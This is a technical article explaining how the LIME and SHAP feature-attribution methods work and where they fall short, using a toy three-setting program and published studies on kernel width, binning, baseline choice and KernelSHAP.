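# The Limits of LIME and SHAP: Explaining Predictions One Feature and One Goal at a Time from Generated Instances

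## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a number that expresses how much one input contributed to one of a model's predictions. Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and the average for all applicants is 20%. An attribution method might divide the 10-point difference among the inputs like this: 8 points for a short credit history, 5 for the size of the loan, and minus 3 for a steady income. The applicant, who can't see inside the model, gets a list of reasons and how much each contributed.

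LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for producing such lists. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, counted the stars that programmers had given to ten explanation tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and these two led. (Stars measure popularity, not quality.)

### Why people ask for explanations

Many accurate models are too large for anyone to read. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, list the usual motives for wanting an explanation: trust, fairness, accountability, and the wish to correct what a model has wrongly learned. They also point out that demand for explanations varies. Loan applicants seldom ask for a reason unless they are rejected. Aircraft collision avoidance has run for years without explanations because engineers can specify the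 problem precisely and check that the planes stay apart. People want explanations when a good test score leaves doubt about what the model has learned.

That doubt is often justified. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, an accident of how the messages were formatted. Nothing in the test score indicated that accuracy would fall to 57.3%, close to chance, on web pages about the same two subjects.

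Their other motivating case is a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether those reasons are sensible.

### A program with three settings

Take a program with three on/off settings, A, B and C. Two formulas give its running time and its energy use, with "on" counting as 1 and "off" as 0:

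Runtime = 100 − 20A − 10B − 30AB

Energy = 50 + 30A − 10B

Lower is better for both. C appears in neither formula, so it changes nothing, and four rows cover all eight combinations.

| A | B | Runtime | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 100 | 50 |
| on | off | 80 | 80 |
| off | on | 90 | 40 |
| on | on | 40 | 70 |

The formulas here are the *model*, a function that takes in a set of values and returns a number. Usually a computer has fitted a model to past data, and the function is too long to write on one line. Each setting is a *feature*, one input variable of the model. A complete set of feature values is an *instance*, and the model's output for an instance is its *prediction*. Runtime and energy are two *goals*, numeric outputs that someone wants to explain or improve. The instance to explain has all three settings on, which gives a runtime of 40 and an energy use of 70.

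The question "Why is the runtime 40?" can only be answered by comparison with another runtime. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that every additive method needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one. Common choices are all zeros, the population average, or a sample of the training data. Here the reference point is the program with everything off, which has a runtime of 100 and an energy of 50. An explanation of runtime must therefore account for a drop of 60, and an explanation of energy must account for a rise of 20.

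Energy is easy. Start at 50, add 30 for A, subtract 10 for B, add nothing for C, and the total is 70. This is an *additive explanation*: a starting value plus one attribution per feature, with a total that equals the prediction or comes close to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

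$\phi_0$ is the starting value, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. Each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ counts as present, with its value from the instance, and 0 if it counts as absent.

Runtime is harder to attribute. If A is switched on first, it saves 20 and B then saves 40. If B is switched on first, it saves 10 and A then saves 50. Both orders account for the full 60, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either. A and B save 30 of that only when both are on, so any method that gives each feature a single number must adopt some rule for dividing that 30. As Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

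Software engineers face larger problems of the same kind as this toy example. *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2025) uses data sets in which every feature is an on/off choice and the measurements include runtime and memory use. *Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, 2026) catalogues 124 tuning and planning tasks. Twelve of them concern execution time and energy consumption, though each of those records just one goal. Another 24 have two or three goals and between 3 and 88 features. One sample task tunes a system that processes streams of data. A configuration near the top of its table has a throughput of 23,075 and a latency of about 159, while one near the bottom has a throughput of 461 and a latency of 8,762. Unlike the toy program, these systems have no known formula against which anyone can check an explanation by hand.

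### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It explains a prediction by fitting a *surrogate*, a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single instance. The surrogate is normally a weighted sum of a few features, and the weights serve as the attributions. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it only needs to feed the model inputs and read the outputs. Its explanations are "local", so a feature that matters near one applicant may not matter near another. Because the surrogate is only an approximation, its total can differ from the prediction it is supposed to explain.

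Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, with the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the prediction and a base value, the average output when no feature is known. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME and five other existing methods produce explanations of the additive form above, and that only the Shapley rule gives that form three properties they considered desirable, including the exact sum. SHAP is now a family of procedures, some of which work on any model, while others use the structure of one type, such as linear models or neural networks.

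LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions. Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. "Explanation" is broader and also covers rules, similar past cases, and statements such as "with a smaller loan you would have qualified". They treat "interpretability" as a property of the model itself, meaning how far a person can predict or audit it from its structure alone, so a model can have clear attributions without being interpretable.

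### Three limits

In common default use, LIME and SHAP share three limits. For each limit, researchers have built variants that get around it.

Both methods give one number per feature, which cannot show an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the toy program, switching A on saves 20 when B is off and 50 when B is on. An engineer who sees only a total for A cannot tell that most of A's benefit disappears without B. Some variants keep more of this information. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of the LIME family, describes Sig-LIME, which uses random forests (large collections of decision trees) to preserve non-linear interactions in the explanation.

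Each explanation also covers one goal. Ribeiro and colleagues explain every class of a classifier separately, and Sarpong and Commey define the model as a function with a single numeric output. Explaining the toy program therefore takes two runs and produces two lists, one for runtime and one for energy. A is a large saving in the runtime list but adds 30 in the energy list. Whether A is worth having depends on how the user weighs time against energy, which neither list shows.

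Merging the goals into one score first avoids the two lists, but loses information about the individual goals. Rayegan and Menzies merged five goals, including risk and effort, for a data set of software projects by measuring each project's distance from the ideal on all five. For one project, SHAP's chart goes from an average of 0.454 to 0.443, with the project's execution-time constraints contributing the biggest reduction. The chart doesn't show whether those constraints lowered the risk, the effort, or something else. (Their chart for BreakDown, a related method, ends at 0.500 for what they present as the same project, so the two charts cannot both show the same model output.) LIMEtree, which fits a tree with several outputs at once, is one of the exceptions to the one-goal limit.

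The last limit is reliance on *generated instances*, artificial inputs that a method makes by changing or recombining feature values. To find out what A does, a method needs the model's output for another instance, and it usually makes one up. This is harmless in the toy program, where all eight combinations run. In a table of loan applicants, however, recombining values can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model will still return an output for that applicant. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), the form of SHAP that mixes values without regard to plausibility routinely evaluates combinations that never arise in practice.

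This problem can also be avoided. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee calculate each attribution by multiplying the feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and its average. The energy formula is linear, so with the all-off point used as the average, A gets 30 × (1 − 0) = 30 and B gets −10, without any queries. The LIME variant s-LIME still generates instances but draws them from the distribution of the data. *ExplainerPFN* estimates attributions from only the data and the predictions, without access to the model, so it does not describe the model's own workings.

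### Explaining a model and explaining the world

An attribution describes a model, and it can be correct about the model but wrong about the system the model predicts. Suppose a company trains a model on logs of the toy program's runtime, in which A and C were always on together or off together. The model learns the formula 100 − 20C − 10B − 30BC, which fits every entry exactly. A faithful explanation of that model attributes a large reduction in runtime to C and none to A. If an engineer relied on this explanation and switched off A while keeping B and C on, the program's runtime would rise from 40 to 90.

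Ribeiro and colleagues built a case like this on purpose. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from seeing the predictions a second time. Still, the explanation was useful because it correctly showed that the classifier relied on snow, which doesn't make an animal a wolf.

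The mismatch is seldom so obvious in medical data. Salih and colleagues trained four types of model to identify which of 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, had had a heart attack, using ten variables about each person. The four were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked the variables differently across them. Body mass index came third in one model, seventh in another and last in the other two. Someone who had trained only one model would have had no sign that another, about as accurate, would give a different ranking.

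Whether to explain the model or the data depends on who is asking, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this choice should decide which version of SHAP to use. One version breaks the statistical links between features, so only features the model uses get credit. The other keeps those links and shares credit among correlated features, so it can credit a feature that the model never receives. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, for example, body mass index still got an attribution because it is correlated with features the model did use.

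For a refused loan applicant, Chen and colleagues favour the version that breaks the links, because the applicant has to get past the bank's model. They tested this on data from the lending site LendingClub by resetting applicants' features to the average, one at a time, in order of attribution. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under that version's ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in their linear model a feature's attribution is almost exactly the amount that resetting it to its average removes from the model's output. A cancer researcher has the opposite need and cares little about any particular model. To test that case, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that shares credit identified more of those 40 genes.

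Respecting the correlations in the data is not enough to find causes. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, simulates customers who decide whether to renew a subscription, then trains a model to predict the decision. SHAP shows that more bug reports raise the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and also renew more. The data don't record that need, so no method that divides credit among the recorded features could assign it any. The model is still fine for forecasting next year's revenue, because bug reports predict renewal well. But a manager who used the SHAP chart to decide how to increase renewals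 would wrongly conclude that the company should release software with more bugs.

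## How LIME builds an explanation

To explain a prediction, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the instance and records the model's output for each one. It then fits the surrogate to these outputs. The surrogate is a weighted sum, and its coefficients serve as the attributions.

For the toy program, LIME tries random combinations of A, B and C, then fits a starting value plus one coefficient per setting to the runtimes. The true formula contains the product 30AB, which no such sum can reproduce, so the coefficients depend on which combinations the fit weights most heavily.

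Ribeiro and colleagues released a Python package alongside their 2016 paper, and it departs from the paper in several places. The package's behaviour matters more in practice because most people run the package. That behaviour has also been fairly stable. According to Ecosyste.ms' index entry for the project, *Lime*, the code had last changed in July 2024 as of May 2025.

### Turning an instance into ones and zeros

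A text classifier may take in long lists of numbers that stand for words, and an explanation in terms of those numbers would not be useful to people. So LIME first describes the instance as a list of simple parts, written $x'$. Each part is a word in a document, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a superpixel) in a photograph, or a feature with a range in a table, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000".

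Every part of the original instance has the value 1. In a generated instance, a 0 means the word is missing, the patch is hidden, or the value is in a different range. For tables, the package sets these ranges by splitting each numerical feature at the quartiles of the training data, so each of the four ranges holds a quarter of the rows. A categorical feature gets a 1 if its category is the same as in the original instance, so the toy program's settings don't need ranges.

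The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches cannot explain that label, because the sepia tone is in every patch.

### Generating and querying the neighbours

For text, the package picks a random number of distinct words, from one up to all of them, and deletes every occurrence of each. For images, it hides each patch independently with a probability of 50%, filling hidden patches with their own average colour (the 2016 paper used grey).

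Tables work differently. A row with a missing income is not a valid input to most models, so the package redraws every value. For each numerical feature, it picks one of the four bins at random, then draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The curve's mean and spread come from the training data in that bin. For categorical features, it uses each category's frequency in the training data, as the LIME tutorial on nbviewer explains.

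LIME draws each feature's value independently. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that two features can be highly correlated in the training data but uncorrelated in the generated instances, so some of these instances may not resemble any real row.

For tabular data, LIME draws samples from the whole range of the training data rather than centring them on the instance it is explaining. In a copy of the code on uithub, the contributor guide's roadmap lists "better ways to sample around a data point for tabular data" among the features still to come.

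LIME then queries the model on every generated instance. In 2016, using 5,000 generated instances, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

### The objective and the kernel

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

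Here $x$ is the instance, $f$ is the model, and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$, normally the weighted sums $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The surrogate with the lowest total is the explanation, $\xi(x)$. For weighted sums, the loss is a weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\big)^2$$

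$N$ is the number of generated instances. For each one, the model takes the full version $z_i$, and the surrogate takes its list of ones and zeros, $z'_i$. The factor $\pi_x(z_i)$ is a proximity weight, which makes errors near the instance cost more than errors far away. For any generated instance $z$, it is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. With a small $\sigma$, the weight falls quickly with distance. The released code takes the square root of this expression, which gives $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the same $\sigma$ gives a neighbourhood √2 times as wide. All the calculations below use the code's version.

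The documentation for LIME and the code give these defaults:

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated instances | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| How LIME makes them | redraws each feature independently | deletes a random set of words | hides each patch with probability ½ |
| Distance | Euclidean, on the ones and zeros | cosine, times 100 | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
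| Most features reported | 10 | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) |

The widths for text and images are very different numbers, but they have the same effect because the code multiplies text distances by 100. In both cases, a copy with half of its parts missing gets a weight of 0.50, and one with nine-tenths missing gets 0.02.

The default for tables is much looser. A generated row gets a weight of 0.41 even if every one of its features has landed in a different bin from the instance's. With ten numerical features, each value falls in the instance's own bin 25% of the time before weighting and counts as doing so 27% of the time after it. An explanation of one row in a table is therefore close to an unweighted fit over the whole range of the data. (Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75 × columns) rather than 0.75 × √columns, which is wider still. Their theorems hold for any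 width.)

### Choosing features and fitting the sum

A surrogate with hundreds of terms would be unreadable, so the 2016 paper sets $\Omega$ to infinity for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ features. Because finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, the paper chooses them approximately with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It then refits the coefficients of the chosen features by ordinary least squares.

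The package keeps the Lasso only as an option. By default, if the user wants six features or fewer, it adds them one by one, choosing the feature that most improves the fit at each step. For more than six, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. The final fit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 instances and a reasonable width, the penalty makes virtually no difference.

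A blog post in the repository uses LIME's coefficients to predict how deleting words will change a random forest's output. The forest gave one message a 57% probability of being about atheism, and LIME's coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. If the surrogate is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 31%. After the deletion, the forest's output was close to that.

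### The toy program and the meaning of "local"

Suppose the training table lists each of the eight combinations of A, B and C once. LIME then generates instances in which each setting is on half of the time. Every setting that is off multiplies the proximity weight by $e^{-1/2\sigma^2}$. Fitting with these weights is the same as fitting without weights to instances in which each setting is on with probability

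$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}$$

The fitted slopes follow from $p$. Switching A on saves 50 when B is on and 20 when B is off. B is on in a share $p$ of the neighbourhood, so A's average saving is $50p + 20(1-p)$, or $20 + 30p$. The same reasoning gives B a saving of $10 + 30p$. The slopes are therefore $-20 - 30p$ for A, $-10 - 30p$ for B and 0 for C. Leaving out the ridge penalty, the surrogate varies with the width like this:

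| Kernel width | $p$ | Slope for A | Slope for B | Surrogate's runtime at the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | −35 | −25 | 47.5 |
| 1.30 (the default for three columns) | 0.57 | −37.2 | −27.2 | 45.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | −46.4 | −36.4 | 40.4 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 1 | −50 | −40 | 40 |

All of these slopes are correct. The −50 is A's contribution when B stays on, as it is in the instance. The −35 is A's average contribution when B is as likely to be off as on. "Local" could mean either of these or anything in between, and the width determines which one the user gets. For energy, the slopes are 30 and −10 at every width because that formula has no interaction.

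In the toy program the width changes only the size of the slopes, but in other models it can also change their sign. If the runtime formula contained +20A − 30AB instead, A's slope would be $20 - 30p$, which is positive at widths above about 0.85 and negative below it. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on measurements of wines, and one of the first four coefficients changed sign. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own implementation of LIME, has the same warning: "By choosing neighbourhood of a different size one can get opposite explanations."

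In the toy program, making the width too small distorts the slopes. At a width of 0.25, a run with one setting off has a weight of about 0.0003. About 625 of the 5,000 generated instances differ from the original only in A, and their combined weight is about 0.2. The ridge penalty has a strength of 1, so it outweighs them and shrinks the slopes from almost −50 and −40 to roughly −9 and −7.

Garreau and von Luxburg plot the coefficients for the wine model, and these also fall to zero as the width approaches zero. They present this as a property of the fit even without a penalty. That can't be true in general, because their own result shows that the coefficients for a linear model don't depend on the width. The penalty is more likely to be the cause.

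A narrow width also gives much weight to only a few instances, so the coefficients vary more between runs. *GLIME* (2023), which proposes a more stable variant of LIME, proves an upper bound on the number of generated instances needed for the coefficients to stabilize. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that bound by about 160,000. The number actually needed may be far lower, but the bound is a reason to be careful about reducing the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. Large widths keep the coefficients from vanishing but make the explanation less specific to the instance.

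### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what tabular LIME's coefficients approach as the number of generated instances grows. They assume that all the features are numerical, the model's output is bounded, and the fit has no penalty and no feature selection. For a large width, the coefficient of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{m}{m-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the instance's bin}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\big]\Big)$$

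where $m$ is the number of bins and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over generated instances. With a little algebra, this becomes the model's average output when feature $j$ is in the instance's bin, minus its average output when feature $j$ is in any other bin. For smaller widths, the same statement holds with weighted averages. It is also how the toy program's slopes came about.

LIME gives a feature that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each LIME coefficient depends only on its own feature's function. If the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature.

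Similar analyses exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula for the coefficients of words and finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for linear models and simple shape detectors. For smooth models, it finds that a patch's coefficient is similar to the sum of its pixels' *integrated gradients*. The integrated gradients method adds up a model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one.

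A drawback of tabular LIME is that any two instances in the same bins get the same explanation, because the instance enters the formula only through its bins. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on the wine model by drawing new instances from the same bins, and found no differences between the explanations beyond sampling noise. Suppose an income bin runs from 30,000 to 45,000 and applicants match on everything else. Those earning 31,000 and 44,000 would get the same explanation, while those earning 44,900 and 45,100 might get quite different ones.

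### When a feature the model uses gets a coefficient near zero

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's coefficient multiplied by a gap, which is the feature's mean in the instance's bin minus the average of its means in the other bins. If the gap is zero, LIME gives the feature a coefficient of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect by changing the number of bins. They used a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance near the middle. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so a value just above zero falls in a bin whose mean is 3.3 above the average of the others. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, so the middle bin's mean equals the average of the others. All ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero, although the model and the instance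 had not changed.

The package has no standard option for five bins, but skewed data can cause the same cancellation with the default four. Suppose the mean incomes in the four quarters are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 60,000. The first, second and fourth average 30,000, which is also the mean of the third, so every applicant in the third quarter would get a coefficient of zero for income.

The zero coefficient can be defended, because moving these applicants' income to one of the other bins at random doesn't change a linear model's output on average. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models, in the previous section, also gives zero to a feature at its average value. But someone who reads the coefficient as a measure of whether the model uses income would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. Garreau and von Luxburg regard the cancellation as a defect, since a user should not be able to erase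 a meaningful feature by changing the bins.

Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), reduced a feature's coefficient to zero by changing only the width. The model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with eight further features that it ignored. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, even though the two features were equally important. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. That analysis used a simplified LIME, which measured distance on the original values rather than on the ones and zeros. With the package's own distance, changing the width cannot remove a feature that a linear model uses. It can still remove one when features interact, as in the +20A − 30AB example, where A's slope is zero at a width of about 0.85.

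### A good fit that misses the instance

The package returns an R² score with each explanation, which is the share of the weighted variation in the model's output that the surrogate accounts for. A high score does not guarantee that the surrogate is accurate at the original instance, because that instance is only one of 5,000 in the fit and the surrogate does not have to match the model's output there.

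Suppose the toy program's settings were numerical, and "on" meant a value in the same quarter of the range as the instance's. LIME would then generate "on" values only a quarter of the time, and weighting with the default width would raise that to an effective $p$ of 0.31. The surrogate would have an R² of 0.86 but would predict a runtime of 54 instead of 40 at the instance. Cases with A and B both on would have only about a tenth of the total weight, so the surrogate would fit them less accurately than the other cases. Nearly half of the weight would be on cases with both off, where the surrogate would be wrong by only 3.

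Binning causes errors even without an interaction. The model's output usually varies within a set of bins while the surrogate's doesn't, so the surrogate can't be right for every instance in them. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg repeated the experiment 100 times with the linear model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and plotted the surrogate's error at the instance. The errors clustered around a value other than zero, as their theory predicted, so generating more instances would not have removed them. The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the instance. Users can compare it with the model's output, 54 against 40 in the example above, to see an error that the R² doesn't show.

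## How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP's starting value and attributions always add up to the prediction, whereas LIME's surrogate gave a runtime of 54 instead of 40 in the example above. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule behind SHAP in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings.

### Averaging over every order

In game theory, a *coalition* $S$ is any group of players, and $v(S)$ is the payoff that group would earn without the others. In the toy program, the players are the settings, a coalition is the set of settings that are on, and the payoff is the runtime. The empty coalition has a payoff of 100, A alone 80, B alone 90, and A with B 40. Adding C to any of these coalitions does not change the payoff.

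A and B each save more if they go on after the other. Shapley's rule is to go through all the orders and take the average:

| Order of switching on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −20 | −40 | 0 |
| A, C, B | −20 | −40 | 0 |
| C, A, B | −20 | −40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | −50 | −10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | −50 | −10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | −50 | −10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−35** | **−25** | **0** |

The averages add up to −60, the whole drop from 100 to 40. A and B each get their own saving (20 and 10) plus half of the extra 30 that they save only when combined. For energy, there is no interaction, so every order gives the same attributions.

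Many orders have the same settings on before A, so the usual formula adds up coalitions instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in payoff when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For A, that share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for C alone, 1/6 for B alone and 1/3 for B with C. A changes the payoff by −20 in the first two cases and by −50 in the last two, so the weighted average is again −35.

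LIME produced the same −35 and −25 at a very large kernel width because the interaction involves only two settings. If a saving required all three settings, Shapley's rule would assign a third of it to each, while LIME with a wide kernel would assign a quarter. Even where the slopes match, LIME's total is too high because its surrogate starts from 107.5 instead of 100.

### The axioms

The main argument for averaging over orders is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. *Efficiency* means that the contributions sum to the total. *Symmetry* means that two players who make the same difference to every coalition get the same amount. *Dummy* means that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, as C does. *Linearity*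 means that if one game's payoffs are the sum of two other games' payoffs, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP can therefore explain a forest one tree at a time and add the results. Linearity also applies to a weighted sum of several goals.

Lundberg and Lee reached the same rule from a different set of properties, one of which is *consistency*. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show a method that fails this test. Their example uses two small decision trees that predict a patient's risk of disease, with equal numbers of people in each leaf. The first tree predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 to the predicted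 risk of anyone with a cough.

An older method, by Saabas, follows the patient down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, where cough matters more. This happens because the second tree splits on cough first and the Saabas method considers only that order. The Shapley value of cough instead rises from 30 to 35.

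Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise from the average risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. But fever and cough play identical roles in that tree, so the study doesn't show whether people would also choose 35 and 25 for the toy program.

### What "absent" means

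The uniqueness theorem applies only once the payoffs are fixed. In the toy program, a setting is absent when it is off. An applicant's age can't be turned off, so before SHAP can use $v(S)$, someone has to define the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) gives three common definitions of the game. The *baseline* game fills in absent features from one fixed reference instance. The *marginal* game, also called interventional, fills them in from many background rows and averages the outputs. The *conditional* game averages only over values that occur together with the known ones (see the next section).

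With the baseline game, a different reference instance gives different attributions for the same prediction of 40:

| Reference instance | Its runtime | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything off | 100 | −35 | −25 | 0 | −60 |
| only A on | 80 | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| only B on | 90 | −50 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| A and B on | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| average of these four | 77.5 | −21.25 | −16.25 | 0 | −37.5 |

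A feature with the same value in the instance and the reference gets zero, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. For an engineer whose program already runs with A on, B accounts for the entire improvement, which reverses the order of importance in the first row. Each answer is correct for its own comparison. The last row gives the marginal game's values when the background data contain the four combinations equally often. By linearity, these values are the averages of the rows above.

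SHAP's documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference value or a summary made by *k*-means, which replaces groups of similar rows with their centres. RDocumentation, which hosts manuals for the statistical language R, recommends up to 500 training rows for two R versions of SHAP. It also allows a single row where features have a natural "off" value, as they do in the toy program.

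Some systems, such as hand-written rules for credit decisions, have no training data. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) built a version of SHAP for such systems that can generate its own background. One option uses counterfactuals, which are altered copies of an instance that lead to a different, desired outcome. That seems a sensible comparison for a refused applicant, who probably cares more about how their application differs from an approved one than from an average one.

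### KernelSHAP

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 algorithms and separate them by two decisions: how to remove a feature, and how to calculate or estimate the values after that. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, works on any model. It has four steps:

1. Choose a coalition of features to treat as present.
2. For each background row, build a generated instance with the present features' values from the original instance and all the other values from that row.
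3. Query the model on these generated instances and average the outputs. The average is $v(S)$.
4. After repeating this for many coalitions, fit a weighted sum to the averages. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The last step is the same kind of regression as LIME's, with a different weight for each coalition:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

Here $\binom{M}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of size $|S|$. For the empty and full coalitions the formula divides by zero, giving them infinite weight, so the fit has to match both of their values exactly. The attributions therefore always add up to the difference between those two values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values when it uses these weights, includes every coalition and has no complexity penalty. LIME's default kernel doesn't have this property.

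KernelSHAP gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, and its weights are symmetric, unlike LIME's. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

In the toy program, with everything off as the reference, the six coalitions between empty and full all have equal weight. The fit gives a starting value of 100 and slopes of −35, −25 and 0. These slopes are the exact Shapley values, but the fit predicts individual configurations poorly. With only A on, it predicts a runtime of 65, while the true runtime is 80. The error is 15 for four of the six coalitions.

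Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional game, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical. As a result, KernelSHAP estimates the marginal game, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) classifies it that way. All the absent values in a generated instance come from the same background row, so they keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlations with the present features. Tabular LIME loses all of these correlations because it draws each feature separately.

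By default, SHAP's Python package evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. That covers every coalition for up to 11 features, so it doesn't need to sample. With 20 features and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes 2,088 coalitions and about 209,000 queries. The R package *kernelshap* is exact by default for up to eight features, and beyond that combines exact calculation with sampling.

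Since version 0.47, the Python package's KernelSHAP also selects the top ten features by default and gives the rest an attribution of zero. The attributions still add up to the right total, but a zero no longer means that the model ignores the feature.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for models made of decision trees without sampling coalitions, because the trees' structure shows which features affect which outputs. Its two versions can give different values.

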